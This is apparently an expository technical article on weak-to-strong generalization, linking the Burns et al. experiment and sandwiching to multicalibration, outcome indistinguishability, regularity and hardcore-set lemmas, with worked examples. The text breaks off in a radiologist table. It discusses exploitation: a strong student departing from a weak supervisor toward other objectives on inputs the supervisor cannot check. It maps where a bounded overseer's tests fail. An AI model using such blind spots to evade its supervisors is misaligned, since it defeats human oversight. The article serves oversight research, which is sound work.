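# Weak-to-strong generalization read through indistinguishability and multicalibration

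## Weak supervisors, strong students and bounded tests

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable machine learning model learns a task from a less capable model's answers and becomes more accurate than those answers. AI safety researchers study it because people face a similar problem when they train AI systems on work they cannot reliably judge. In the experiments, a small model stands in for the people and a large model for the AI system.

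When the large model disagrees with the small one, the disagreement may be a correction, where the new answer is closer to the truth, or exploitation, where the new answer serves some other objective and the small model cannot detect it. Describing such cases requires an account of what a limited judge can and cannot check. The theory of prediction provides one, which rates a set of predictions by whether any test from a fixed, limited collection can find fault with them.

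### The weak-to-strong experiment

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI named the effect and set up the experiment, which uses three training runs on a task with known correct answers. First, they fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct answers (fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower task). This model is the weak supervisor, and its predictions on new examples are the weak labels. Second, they fine-tune a larger pretrained model, the strong student, on the weak labels. Third, they fine-tune the same large model, from its original state, on the correct answers. This last run gives a ceiling, which estimates how well the large model can do the task when its labels contain none of the supervisor's mistakes.

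The team used base models from the GPT-4 family, spanning seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. They tested them on 22 language datasets converted to yes-or-no questions, on chess puzzles, and on reward modeling, where a model predicts which of several chatbot replies a person will prefer. Students beat their supervisors in almost every pairing, but the margins varied widely between tasks.

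For an input x, let y(x) be the correct answer, w(x) the weak label and s(x) the student's answer. On yes-or-no questions, y(x) is 0 or 1, while w(x) and s(x) can also be probabilities in between. The student departs from its supervisor by s(x) − w(x) on that input.

Burns and colleagues score a student by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor's accuracy)

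Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of the questions right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 85%. The student has gained 15 points out of a possible 25, so its PGR is 0.6. A student that matches its supervisor scores 0, one that matches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor scores below 0. The score becomes unstable when the supervisor is close to the ceiling, because a point of noise is then a large share of the gap.

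PGR is also a net figure. If we round all answers to yes or no, each time the student departs from the supervisor, it either corrects a mistake or spoils a right answer. The student's gain in accuracy is the share of inputs it corrects minus the share it spoils. In the example, a gain of 15 points could come from a student that corrects 15% of the inputs and spoils none, or from one that corrects 35% and spoils 20%. Both have a PGR of 0.6, but few people would want to rely on the second student as they might on the first.

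A student is trained to agree with its weak supervisor's labels, so it is not obvious why it should do better than the supervisor. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, a student that simply fits those labels should reproduce them, mistakes included, for a PGR of zero. They suggest that pretraining has already given the large model a good representation of the task, so the weak labels only have to elicit an existing ability. On this account, the student's gain depends heavily on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. A weak model's errors depend on the input, which makes them harder to deal with than random noise spread evenly over the labels. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) extends this point to choosing among several supervisors. A student takes on only part of a supervisor's error, and which part depends on the student, so the most accurate supervisor need not be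 the best one to learn from.

Burns and colleagues also give two reasons why their set-up may be easier than supervising superhuman models. First, a future model that has read a great deal of human writing may already represent what a human supervisor would answer, so it could copy human mistakes more easily than today's large models copy those of small ones. Second, their strong models had seen human-level work in pretraining, quite possibly including questions similar to those in the tests. There would be no such examples of superhuman work, so superhuman skill might be harder to elicit.

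### Sandwiching

The experiment resembles an earlier proposal with human participants. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) developed an idea that Ajeya Cotra had proposed in 2021 and called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task at which a model's ability lies between a typical person's and an expert's. Non-experts then try to get the model to do the task reliably. They may use any tools, including the model, but no advice or written material from experts. The experts take part only at the end, when they judge how well the non-experts did.

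Medical advice is the standard illustration. A language model has been trained on far more medical research than any one clinician has read, but also on a good deal of outdated and false material. People with no medical training try to get it to give only sound advice, without consulting a clinician or opening a medical text. Clinicians then grade the result. Without expert help, the non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with a system better than all experts, except that here clinicians can still catch the mistakes.

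A full program of this kind has two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts keep trying until they are satisfied with the model, and then experts evaluate it. In the outer loop, researchers revise the oversight method and start again. They hope to find methods that work in the inner loop on the first attempt, because the outer loop relies on expert evaluation, which will not be available for a system beyond any expert.

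Bowman and colleagues relaxed the design for their own trial. Their participants talked to a fixed model instead of retraining it, and the grading relied on an existing answer key instead of live experts. The weak-to-strong experiment keeps the answer key, restores the training, and replaces the non-experts with a small model. Burns and colleagues note the resemblance, citing both Cotra and a separate 2022 proposal by Samuel Bowman for testing oversight methods without human participants. All of these designs are sandwiching in the broad sense, in which the supervisor is weaker than the model and someone or something better than the supervisor does the grading.

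The designs differ in how much the supervisor can do. Non-experts in a sandwiching experiment can question the model, compare its answers, or have two copies argue opposite sides. The weak model in the basic weak-to-strong experiment only provides labels.

They also differ in what could go wrong. Sandwiching starts from a model that can do a task but does not reliably use that ability as people intend. If a small model replaces the non-experts, this problem may disappear, because two models from one family may differ only in ability. The weaker model's best option could then be to accept the stronger one's answers. An experiment on such a pair can produce many corrections, but it is poorly suited to detecting exploitation.

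### Calibration, multiaccuracy and multicalibration

An accuracy score measures the size of a predictor's error, while the conditions below concern where the error lies among the inputs. Let h be any predictor, such as w or s, that gives each input a number between 0 and 1. E is the average over all inputs, and E[… | h(x) = v] is the average over the inputs for which h predicts v.

Calibration is the oldest of the conditions. In the definition that Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, give, h is perfectly calibrated if

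E[y(x) | h(x) = v] = v, for every value v that h takes.

When a calibrated forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain, it rains 60% of the time. Calibration is useful to people who have to act on a forecast. Suppose carrying an umbrella on a dry day means a loss of 0.1, and being caught in the rain without one means a loss of 0.9. Someone who knew the true probability of rain would do best to carry the umbrella whenever that probability was at least 0.1. The same rule, applied to a calibrated forecast, is still the best rule that uses only the forecast.

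Predictions can have the correct overall average without being calibrated. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (Dwork, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two equally likely inputs whose answers are both fair coin tosses. A predictor that assigns 0 to one input and 1 to the other has an average prediction of 1/2, which matches the average answer. But when the prediction is 1, the answer is 1 only half the time.

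Calibration is a weak requirement because an uninformative predictor can satisfy it. A forecaster who announces the yearly average every morning is perfectly calibrated. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, treated this as a fairness problem. They imagined a lender whose algorithm gives every member of a disadvantaged community the community's average likelihood of repaying, which is low. The predictions are calibrated within the community, but members who would have repaid are still denied loans.

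Their remedy was to demand good predictions on many overlapping groups at once, namely all the groups that some limited kind of computation can pick out. To state this, fix a class F of functions f that take each input to a number between 0 and 1. A function that is 1 on a group and 0 elsewhere marks out that group. In the notation of Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2023), in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, with y for the truth, h is multiaccurate with tolerance ε if

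|E[f(x) · (y(x) − h(x))]| ≤ ε, for every f in F.

y(x) − h(x) is the predictor's error, so the condition requires the errors to nearly cancel on every group that F can mark. A calibrated predictor can fail this condition. For example, if half of the inputs are of type A, all with answer 1, and the other half are of type B, all with answer 0, then a predictor that always outputs 1/2 is calibrated. But if F contains the function that marks type A, the left side is 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4.

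This version of the formula averages over all inputs, so it gives small groups little protection. With ε = 0.01, every answer for a group that makes up 1% of the inputs could be wrong without breaking the condition. In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) average within each group instead, which makes the condition stricter for small groups.

Multicalibration applies the requirement separately at each predicted value:

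|E[f(x) · (y(x) − h(x)) | h(x) = v]| ≤ ε, for every f in F and every value v that h takes.

In practice researchers exempt values that h gives very rarely, since no reasonable amount of data could check them. The coin example above already separates this condition from multiaccuracy. If F contains only the function that equals 1 everywhere, the predictor there is perfectly multiaccurate, while at v = 1 the error averages 1/2. One might then think that multiaccuracy and ordinary calibration together amount to multicalibration. A small constructed case shows that they do not. Take four equally common kinds of input:

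| Group | Prediction | Share of answers equal to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| B | 1/4 | 0 |
| A | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| B | 3/4 | 1 |

Over both groups together, a quarter of the inputs with prediction 1/4 have answer 1, and three quarters of those with prediction 3/4 do, so the predictor is calibrated. Within each group, the predictions and the answers both average 1/2, so it is also multiaccurate for the two groups. But half of the inputs in group A with prediction 1/4 have answer 1. In that group, the prediction 1/4 is too low and the prediction 3/4 is too high, and the errors cancel in the average. Multicalibration does not allow errors within a group to cancel across predicted values.

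*How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (2025) shows how much such cancellation can hide. It constructs a predictor whose error is in effect pseudorandom, a fixed pattern that no function in the class can distinguish from noise, so the predictor passes multiaccuracy. If no function in the class tracks the truth too closely, the predictor can still be useless for classifying inputs, even though some function in the class does better than guessing.

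### When no test tells the predictions from the outcomes

Multiaccuracy and multicalibration have a second description, which is the more useful one here. Dwork and colleagues introduced it in their 2020 paper as outcome indistinguishability. Their illustration is a medical board that audits a program for predicting five-year survival. The board receives patient files. In some batches each file carries the patient's actual outcome. In others it carries a simulated outcome, the result of tossing a coin that comes up "survived" with the probability that the program predicted for that patient. If no test available to the board accepts real files noticeably more or less often than simulated ones, the program's predictions are indistinguishable from the outcomes for that board. In symbols, with y'(x) for the simulated outcome, the requirement is

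|Pr[A(x, y(x)) = 1] − Pr[A(x, y'(x)) = 1]| ≤ ε, for every test A in the class.

Each group in the definition of multiaccuracy, marked by a function f, gives a test that accepts a file when the patient belongs to the group and survived. The test accepts real files with probability E[f(x) · y(x)] and simulated files with probability E[f(x) · h(x)]. The difference, E[f(x) · (y(x) − h(x))], is the quantity in the definition of multiaccuracy. Conversely, any test that sees only a file and an outcome is defined by two groups, the patients it accepts if they survived and the patients it accepts if they died. If the errors nearly cancel on both groups, the test accepts real and simulated files at nearly the same rate.

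If the board also sees the predicted probability on each file, it can restrict a test to patients with a particular prediction, and the same argument leads to multicalibration. Dwork and colleagues describe two further levels of access, where the board can query the program about patients it chooses or read the program's code. These are much more demanding because, under plausible assumptions from complexity theory, the size of a predictor that satisfies them cannot stay polynomial in the size of the tests and in 1/ε.

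Passing a bounded set of tests is much easier than being right. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that there is always a multicalibrated predictor not much larger than the computations in the class, however complicated the truth is. In an extreme example from Dwork and colleagues, half of the patients are certain to survive and the rest are certain to die, but no efficient observer can tell the two groups apart better than by guessing. Predicting 1/2 for every patient then passes every efficient test, even though it is off by 1/2 for every patient. A set of inputs on which every function in F does barely better than a coin flip is called a hardcore set, and it is the purest example of inputs that a limited judge cannot check.

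The judge cannot tell this case from real chance. Gopalan and Hu make a similar point about squared error. A large error can mean that the world is random, or that it is deterministic but too complex for the predictors under consideration, and the error alone does not show which. Knowing the true probabilities would distinguish the two cases. Dwork and colleagues show that if tests also had access to them, one very simple test would force a predictor to be close to the truth wherever the truth is nearly deterministic.

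The fairness literature gave these conditions their current names, but multiaccuracy is an older idea. Casacuberta and colleagues observe that it is exactly the notion of indistinguishability that Luca Trevisan, Madhur Tulsiani and Salil Vadhan studied in complexity theory in 2009. They asked how well a simple function can imitate a complicated one when only a limited family of tests is available to tell the two apart.

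### The supervisor class

In the weak-to-strong experiment, let F be the supervisor class, the set of functions that a supervisor of a given capacity can compute and use as tests. For a small neural network, F might be every function that a network of its size can compute. For a human grader, F might be every judgment that such a person can reach in ten minutes with the materials at hand, which is harder to write down but the same in principle. Whether inputs are indistinguishable depends on the choice of F. A larger F contains more tests, so a better supervisor may easily sort into groups inputs that look alike to a weaker one.

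F stands for a level of capacity. The labels w come from one supervisor at that level, which may do worse than the best function in F. It may have seen too few examples, its training may have stopped at a poor solution, or a human grader may have been tired. Casacuberta and colleagues remark that even when the truth belongs to F, finding it from examples can be computationally hard. So the weak labels can contain mistakes that are not due to limited capacity.

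A short deduction shows how to recognize some of these mistakes. Suppose that w fails multiaccuracy, so that some f in F has E[f(x) · (y(x) − w(x))] = c with c different from zero. Now add c · f(x) to every weak label. The average squared error of the new labels is

E[(y − w)²] − 2c · E[f · (y − w)] + c² · E[f²].

The middle term equals −2c², and the last is at most c² because f lies between 0 and 1, so the error falls by at least c². If w is too low by 0.2 on average over a group that makes up half of the inputs, then c = 0.1 and the repair removes at least 0.01 of squared error. The repair adds one function from F, so it needs hardly more capacity than the supervisor already has. If a supervisor's labels satisfy multiaccuracy, no mistakes of this kind remain, up to the tolerance. No test in F can detect the remaining error when run over all the inputs, and multicalibration extends this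 to tests run only over inputs that share a label.

Someone has to know y(x) to carry out the repair, or even to discover that it is needed. In lending, the answers become known when borrowers repay or default. In a weak-to-strong experiment, the supervisor never sees the answers to the questions it labels, because the experimenters reserve them for the ceiling run and for grading. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) partly addresses the lack of clean labels with methods that estimate and reduce multicalibration error from weak labels alone. In its test on artificial data, the process that turns true labels into weak ones is known, and the error of the estimates shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. The process that produces a less capable supervisor's mistakes is not known.

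A strong student could therefore depart from its weak supervisor on two different kinds of input. On the first kind, the supervisor made an avoidable mistake, and another function in F would have given a better answer. On the second, no function in F does much better than chance, so no supervisor of that capacity could tell a good change from a bad one. Which kind of input does the student depart on, and does it improve on the supervisor's answers there?

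## Inputs that a bounded supervisor cannot tell apart

Theorems from complexity theory let us separate a weak supervisor's avoidable mistakes from the rest. They show how to divide the inputs of any task into a small number of cells. Within each cell, no function in the supervisor class F predicts the truth noticeably better than the cell's average answer. A supervisor whose labels match these averages makes almost no avoidable mistakes.

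### A task with three bits

A small made-up task is enough to check each theorem by hand. An input is three fair coin flips, g, a and b. If g = 0, the answer is 1. If g = 1, the answer is a XOR b ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when a and b differ and 0 when they match.

| g | a and b | Share of inputs | Answer y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | anything | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | different | 1/4 | 1 |
| 1 | the same | 1/4 | 0 |

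Each function in F reads only one of the bits g, a and b.

A function that always answers 1 is wrong only when g = 1 and a = b, which happens a quarter of the time. No function in F has a lower error rate, although someone who could read all three bits would make no mistakes. Reading g shows which inputs are easy, but when g = 1 the answer is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. Reading a does not help, because the answer is 1 for three quarters of the inputs whether a is 0 or 1, and the same is true of b.

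### A simple stand-in for the truth

Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan proved what is now usually called the Regularity Lemma in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*, and the other results build on it. For any truth y, class F and tolerance ε, there is a predictor h that combines only about 1/ε² functions from F and is multiaccurate with tolerance ε, so h can serve as a simple stand-in for y.

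In the three-bit task, the true label depends on all three bits, but the stand-in uses only g, predicting 1 when g = 0 and 1/2 when g = 1. It is right when g = 0. When g = 1, it is too low by 1/2 on half of the inputs and too high by 1/2 on the other half. No single bit separates the two halves, so the errors cancel exactly on every test in F.

Trevisan and colleagues similarly write that, in the general case, the stand-in may make many mistakes, but functions in F cannot distinguish the inputs where it is too high from those where it is too low. They also show that if the truth is always 0 or 1, no function in F can have much less than half the stand-in's average error.

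One of their two proofs builds the stand-in step by step. For values between 0 and 1, start with h(x) = 1/2 everywhere and repeat the following:

1. Search F for a test f whose average product with the error, E[f · (y − h)], is above ε or below −ε.
2. If there is one, add ε · f(x) to every prediction, or subtract it if the average was negative. Move any prediction that is now above 1 or below 0 back to that limit.
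3. If there is none, stop.

When the procedure stops, h passes every test, so it only remains to show that it does stop. The proof tracks the average squared error, using the same algebra that measured the value of a single repair to a supervisor's labels. When the average product is positive, an update reduces the squared error by

2ε · E[f · (y − h)] − ε² · E[f²].

The first term is more than 2ε² and the second is at most ε², so each update reduces the average squared error by more than ε². The negative case works the same way. Moving out-of-range predictions back to 0 or 1 cannot increase the error, since the true values lie between 0 and 1. Every initial prediction is off by at most 1/2, so the average squared error starts at no more than 1/4 and there can be at most 1/(4ε²) updates. Trevisan and colleagues let values run from −1 to 1, which gives a bound of 1/ε².

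Suppose ε = 0.05 in the three-bit task, and the search keeps returning the test that equals 1 when g = 0. The test's average product with the error starts at 1/2 · 1/2 = 0.25. Each update raises the predictions for g = 0 by 0.05 and lowers the product by 0.025. After eight updates, those predictions are 0.9 and the product is 0.05, so the procedure stops, well within the limit of 100 updates. The predictions for g = 1 stay at 1/2 because no test in F detects an error there.

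The guarantee covers tests in F and may fail for slightly stronger ones. A class of tests that read two bits at a time contains a XOR b, whose average product with this stand-in's error is 1/8. Trevisan and colleagues prove that such failures are unavoidable in general. Some truths are too hard for any circuit of the stand-in's size to predict, but a moderately larger circuit can compute them. If the tests include circuits of that larger size, the truth is itself one of the tests, and that test distinguishes it from the stand-in.

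Dwork and Tankala (2025) partly overcome this obstacle in *Supersimulators*. They prove that every yes-or-no function, including a randomized one, has a stand-in that even tests polynomially larger than the stand-in cannot distinguish from the function with constant advantage. They avoid the counterexample by letting the size of the tests depend on the function, up to a fixed maximum.

### From a stand-in to a partition

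Multiaccuracy allows errors at one predicted value to cancel errors at another, and multicalibration does not. To use the stronger condition, group together all inputs that receive the same prediction. These groups are the cells. The Multicalibration Theorem, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved and Casacuberta and colleagues restate in terms of partitions, holds for any truth, any class F and any tolerances ε and γ. It provides a partition into at most a constant times 1/ε cells. In every cell P that holds at least a share γ of the inputs,

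|E[f(x) · (y(x) − v) | x in P]| ≤ ε, for every f in F,

where v is the average answer in the cell. A circuit that consults a limited number of functions from F can work out which cell an input belongs to.

No test in F can therefore distinguish the answers in a cell from tosses of a coin that comes up 1 with probability v. This probability can vary between cells but is the same for every input within a cell. Once someone limited to tests in F knows an input's cell, the rest of the input is almost useless for predicting the answer.

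The three-bit task has two cells, one for each value of g. When g = 0, the answer is always 1. When g = 1, the answer is 1 half the time, and fixing any one bit doesn't change that. Both cells satisfy the condition exactly.

We could not have found these cells from accuracy alone, because always answering 1 is already as accurate as anything in F. But if we treat all the inputs as one cell with average 3/4, the test for g = 0 gives 1/2 · (1 − 3/4) = 1/8, which breaks the condition for any ε below 1/8. Casacuberta and colleagues give a similar example for much more powerful classes. In their example, the true label is 1 with probability 3/4 when the first bit of the input is 0, and always 1 otherwise. Even very large circuits can do almost no better than always guessing 1, yet a test that reads only the first bit can distinguish these labels from flips of a coin with fixed bias.

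Building the partition takes two changes to the earlier procedure. First, the search must look inside the cells. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues do this by repeatedly correcting a group on which the current predictions are not calibrated. The stopping argument also works for a version that corrects all the cells at once, as a short deduction shows. For each test f, this version computes |E[f · (y − h)]| within each cell and averages the results, weighting each cell by its share of the inputs. If the average is above some tolerance ε′, it adds ε′ · f(x) to h in the cells where the expectation is positive and subtracts it where the expectation is negative. By the same algebra as before, each update reduces the squared error by more than ε′², so there are at most 1/(4ε′²) updates.

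The second change is to merge cells. Each update can split the inputs into more groups, so without merging, the partition can become very complicated. In 2008, Omer Reingold and three co-authors published a partition theorem of this kind, in which the complexity grows exponentially as the tolerance shrinks. Casacuberta and colleagues credit merging with reducing this growth to polynomial. They round the predictions to a grid with spacing ε/2 and combine inputs with the same rounded value, which leaves about 40 cells when ε = 0.05. Rounding changes each prediction by at most ε/4.

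If small cells had no guarantee, merging many of them could produce a large cell without one. The condition in the search is therefore an average over all cells, weighted by size. Setting ε′ = εγ/2 then keeps the final error below ε in every cell with at least a share γ of the inputs. Replacing each prediction by the cell's true average can at most double the tolerance. The limit on the number of updates becomes 1/(ε²γ²).

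Each update uses one function from F, so this limit agrees with the version of the theorem in *Characterizing the Distinguishability of Product Distributions Through Multicalibration* (Marcussen, Putterman and Vadhan). Casacuberta and colleagues had given a count of order 1/ε² that did not depend on γ. Marcussen and colleagues thank Pranay Tankala for a correction to the theorem's statement.

The tests so far use one input at a time, but a judge might learn more from many. Marcussen and colleagues study a judge who receives k samples from one of two sources and must decide which source they came from. To predict the source, they partition the inputs into cells. This lets them replace each source with a stand-in that small circuits cannot tell from the original. The two stand-ins are identical within every cell and differ only in how often each cell occurs. A small circuit cannot outperform,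 by more than 2kε, what an unlimited judge could do on the stand-ins by counting cells, even though the circuit sees the original sources. A larger sample therefore helps a bounded judge mainly when the two sources produce the cells at different rates.

### Hardcore sets

Even if every function in a class gets at least a share δ of the inputs wrong, the functions may fail on different inputs. In the three-bit task, the function that always answers 1 is wrong when g = 1 and a = b. The function that answers 1 only when g = 0 is wrong when g = 1 and a ≠ b. The two functions have the same error rate but are never wrong on the same input.

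Russell Impagliazzo proved in 1995 that a single hardcore set nevertheless exists for the whole class. His Hardcore Lemma gave this set a density of δ, meaning that it contains at least a share δ of all inputs. In 2005, Thomas Holenstein raised the density to 2δ, which is the best possible because a function that guesses on a set of density 2δ and is right everywhere else has an error rate of δ.

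The lowest error rate in the three-bit task is δ = 1/4, so a hardcore set of density 2δ would contain half of the inputs. The set where g = 1 has that size, and every function in F that answers 0 or 1 is right on exactly half of it. A hardcore set can't be larger than this. If no function in F beats chance on a set of density ρ, then every function in F is wrong on at least ρ/2 of all inputs. The function that always answers 1 is wrong on only 1/4 of all inputs, so ρ is at most 1/2.

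Strictly speaking, the lemma does not apply to this task, because it assumes that the truth is hard for a larger class than F, consisting of circuits that combine many functions from F. Here, three one-bit functions are enough to compute the truth, so circuits in the larger class can compute it without error. The hardcore set still exists, and a theorem that makes no assumption about the larger class can account for it.

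### A hardcore set inside each cell

Casacuberta and colleagues prove such a theorem by working through the partition cell by cell. For a cell with average answer v, let b be the smaller of v and 1 − v. They call b the balance, and it equals the error rate of someone who always gives the cell's more common answer. Every cell with at least a share γ of the inputs contains a hardcore set that makes up a share 2b of the cell. On that set, no function in F is right with probability greater than

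1/2 + ε / (2b(1 − b)).

The theorem holds regardless of how hard the truth is. An easy truth produces lopsided cells, where b and the hardcore sets are both small.

Consider a cell of 1,000 inputs, 900 with answer 1 and 100 with answer 0, so that v = 0.9 and b = 0.1. To form the hardcore set, take all 100 inputs with answer 0 and a random 100 of those with answer 1. Together they make up 20% of the cell, or 2b. To see why F does badly on them, write E₁[f] for the average of a test f over the cell's inputs with answer 1, and E₀[f] for its average over those with answer 0. Splitting the cell by answer gives

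E[f · (y − v)] = v(1 − v) · (E₁[f] − E₀[f]).

The left side is at most ε in absolute value, so the two averages differ by at most ε/(v(1 − v)), which is about 0.11 when ε = 0.01. If f is used to guess the answer, it is right on the balanced set with probability 1/2 + (E₁[f] − E₀[f])/2, which is at most about 0.56.

This argument treats the 100 randomly chosen inputs as representative of all 900. If F contains enough functions, one of them may fit the random choice by luck. Casacuberta and colleagues therefore first prove the theorem for weighted inputs, where the 900 together have the same total weight as the 100. Their version for ordinary sets limits the number of functions in F relative to the number of inputs.

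The constant prediction in each cell also accounts for the factor of 2 in the density. Trevisan and colleagues derived the Hardcore Lemma from their stand-in h by giving each input the weight |y(x) − h(x)|. The density of a weighted set is its average weight divided by its largest weight. The average is at least δ, since otherwise the stand-in could be turned into too good a predictor, but the largest weight can be as high as 1, so this guarantees a density of only δ. When h equals v throughout a cell, the average weight is 2v(1 − v) and the largest is the larger of v and 1 − v, so the density is 2b.

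*How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* shows that a weaker condition than multicalibration, ordinary calibration combined with a weighted form of multiaccuracy, also achieves the optimal density. Its complexity is close to that of multiaccuracy alone, which yields half the optimal density (Casacuberta Puig, 2025, *On Learning, Fairness, and Complexity*).

The original lemma follows from combining the cells. If a predictor gives each cell's more common answer, its error rate is the average of b over the cells, weighted by size. This predictor belongs to the larger class in the lemma, so if every predictor in that class errs on at least a fraction δ of the inputs, the average of b must be at least δ. The hardcore sets then cover at least a fraction 2δ of the inputs, apart from small corrections for cells that are tiny or nearly constant. In the three-bit task, b is 0 where g = 0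 and 1/2 where g = 1, so the hardcore set is the entire cell where g = 1, which gives the density of 1/2.

As Marcussen and colleagues point out, an efficient test can recognize the cells but perhaps not a hardcore set. The two are the same in the three-bit task, where a supervisor can read g and know that the answer is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In the cell of 1,000 inputs, however, the hardcore set contains only 200. The average answer is 1/2 on those 200 inputs and 0.9 on the whole cell, so a test that marked them would give 0.2 · (0.5 − 0.9) = −0.08. That violates the condition for ε = 0.01, so F contains no such test. A supervisor could know that one answer in ten in this cell is 0 and still be unable to identify the hardcore inputs.

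### What the theorems require

These guarantees are all approximate, and they are weakest where the supervisor is nearly always right. With ε = 0.05 and b = 0.1, the upper limit on F's accuracy on the hardcore set is about 78%. With the same ε and b = 0.02, the limit exceeds 100%, so it doesn't constrain F. The guarantees are useful for a cell where the common answer is right 98% of the time only if ε is well below 0.02.

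Small cells are exempt from the guarantee, so with 40 cells and γ = 0.001, as much as 4% of the inputs may have none. Rare kinds of input can all fall into that share, however important they are. Lowering γ shrinks the exempt share but raises the worst-case number of updates, 1/(ε²γ²), which is 400 million for ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.001. An actual run can be much shorter, as in the three-bit task.

Finding which cell an input belongs to can also take more capacity than F has. The circuit that sorts inputs into cells may combine a great many functions from F, whereas a supervisor limited to F may be able to compute only one. The cell averages are the best predictions available with tests from F, but they may be somewhat beyond what any one such supervisor can compute.

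Even when a simple partition exists, finding it can be hard. Each round of the procedure has to find a function in F that correlates with the remaining error, if there is one. This task is called weak agnostic learning. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that an efficient method for either this task or learning multicalibrated predictors would give an efficient method for the other. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the worst-case running time grows at least as fast as some fixed power of the number of functions in the class, which is enormous for even a small neural network. In practice, researchers would have to search with some learning algorithm, which might fail to find a test even if one exists.

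The procedure also needs a lot of data. For groups that each make up at least a fraction γ of the population, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a sample of order log|F| / (ε^5.5 · γ^1.5) is enough. Halving ε multiplies this figure by about 45. Part of the difficulty is that the cells in each round depend on the results of earlier rounds on the same data, so the procedure can overfit the sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues control this with techniques from differential privacy, which limit how much any one example can affect the result.

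Like the repair of a supervisor's labels, the procedure needs true outcomes. If we run it on the labels, it finds cells that fit the labels rather than the outcomes. In the three-bit task, a supervisor who always answers 1 would produce a single cell with average 1, which hides that half of the inputs are hard. Experimenters in a weak-to-strong study could avoid this because they have the true outcomes, which are unavailable to people supervising a model on questions that nobody can answer.

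Researchers can describe F for a small network and search it imperfectly, but nobody can write down F for a human grader. Researchers could ask many graders to look for a pattern in the errors, and any pattern they found would show that the inputs were distinguishable. If the graders found nothing, humans might be unable to tell the inputs apart, or nobody might have thought of the right question.

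## What a student's departure looks like to its supervisor

A student's departure from the weak label can correct it or make it worse, depending on how the departure compares with the supervisor's error on the same input. For squared error, a short derivation gives the exact relationship.

### When a departure helps

Write d(x) = s(x) − w(x) for the departure. The student's mistake y − s equals the supervisor's mistake y − w minus d. Squaring and averaging over all inputs gives

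E[(y − s)²] = E[(y − w)²] + E[d²] − 2E[d · (y − w)].

On the right-hand side, the first term is the supervisor's error and the second is the misfit, the average squared departure. The last term is twice the overlap between the departure and the supervisor's mistake. A departure lowers the error only if twice the overlap exceeds the misfit. The misfit can be computed from the student's and supervisor's answers alone, but computing the overlap also requires the true answers.

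For yes-or-no answers, this agrees with simple counting. A departure that corrects a mistake adds to both the overlap and the misfit, while one that makes a right answer wrong adds only to the misfit. The earlier student, which corrects 35% of the inputs and spoils 20%, has an overlap of 0.35 and a misfit of 0.55, so its gain is again 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.15.

When answers are probabilities, a student's departure can also be in the right direction but too large. Suppose the supervisor answers 0.5 on a group whose true average is 0.6. If the student raises every answer by 0.1, the average squared error falls by 0.01. Raising them by 0.2 leaves the error unchanged, and raising them by 0.3 increases it by 0.03.

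The misfit alone is a poor guide to the student's error. If the supervisor's error is W and the misfit is M, the triangle inequality puts the square root of the student's error between |√W − √M| and √W + √M. When W and M are equal, the student's error could be anywhere from zero to four times the supervisor's. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) rules out the high end of this range by making assumptions about the student class that ensure the overlap is at least as large as the misfit. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to other losses, including cross-entropy, which is common in classification.

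The supervisor's error rate doesn't determine how well the student performs either. Burns and colleagues made several sets of artificial weak labels by flipping true labels in different patterns, always matching the error rate of a real weak model. Students trained on different sets performed very differently.

### Departures within a cell

Now suppose the supervisor does about as well as its class allows and answers every input with the average v of its cell. On one cell, the student's squared error is

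Var(y) + (E[s] − v)² + Var(s) − 2Cov(s, y),

with all averages taken over that cell. This follows because the average square of y − s is its variance plus the square of its mean. Cov(s, y) is the covariance, E[s · y] − E[s] · E[y], which is positive when the student tends to answer higher where the truth is 1.

The supervisor's own error on the cell is Var(y), since its answer there is constant. The other three terms come from the student. If the student shifts the cell's average answer, the second term increases the error, because v was already the right average. Varying the answers within the cell adds Var(s) to the error, and only the covariance term can reduce it.

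But inside a cell, every function f in F has almost no covariance with the truth y. Since v is the cell's average, Cov(f, y) equals E[f · (y − v)], which the partition theorem keeps within ε of zero. A student in F can therefore improve on the cell average by at most 2ε. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) prove this bound in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* for cells defined directly by covariance. Except in the small cells that the theorem exempts, any sizeable improvement on such a supervisor has to come from a function outside F.

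The formula also gives a lower bound on the error added by departures at the supervisor's own level. The squared shift and Var(s) add up to the misfit on the cell, so a student in F raises the error there by at least the misfit minus 2ε. With ε = 0.01, a student in F that departs from the supervisor by 0.3 on every input raises the squared error by at least 0.07.

Being outside F is necessary but not sufficient for a large improvement. An experiment by Alur and colleagues with chest X-rays shows how small the improvement can be. They took eight leading X-ray classifiers as the class and tested whether radiologists could add anything. All eight classifiers predicted a partly or fully collapsed lung for 148 of 500 patients, so none could tell these patients apart. Three radiologists partly could, and one correctly identified 84.0% of the patients in this group who had the condition and 42.9%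 of those who did not.

The published rates match 106 patients with the condition and 42 without it, which makes it possible to count what would happen if each radiologist replaced the classifiers:

| Radiologist | Mistakes corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 17 |
| 2 | 20 | 29 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 |

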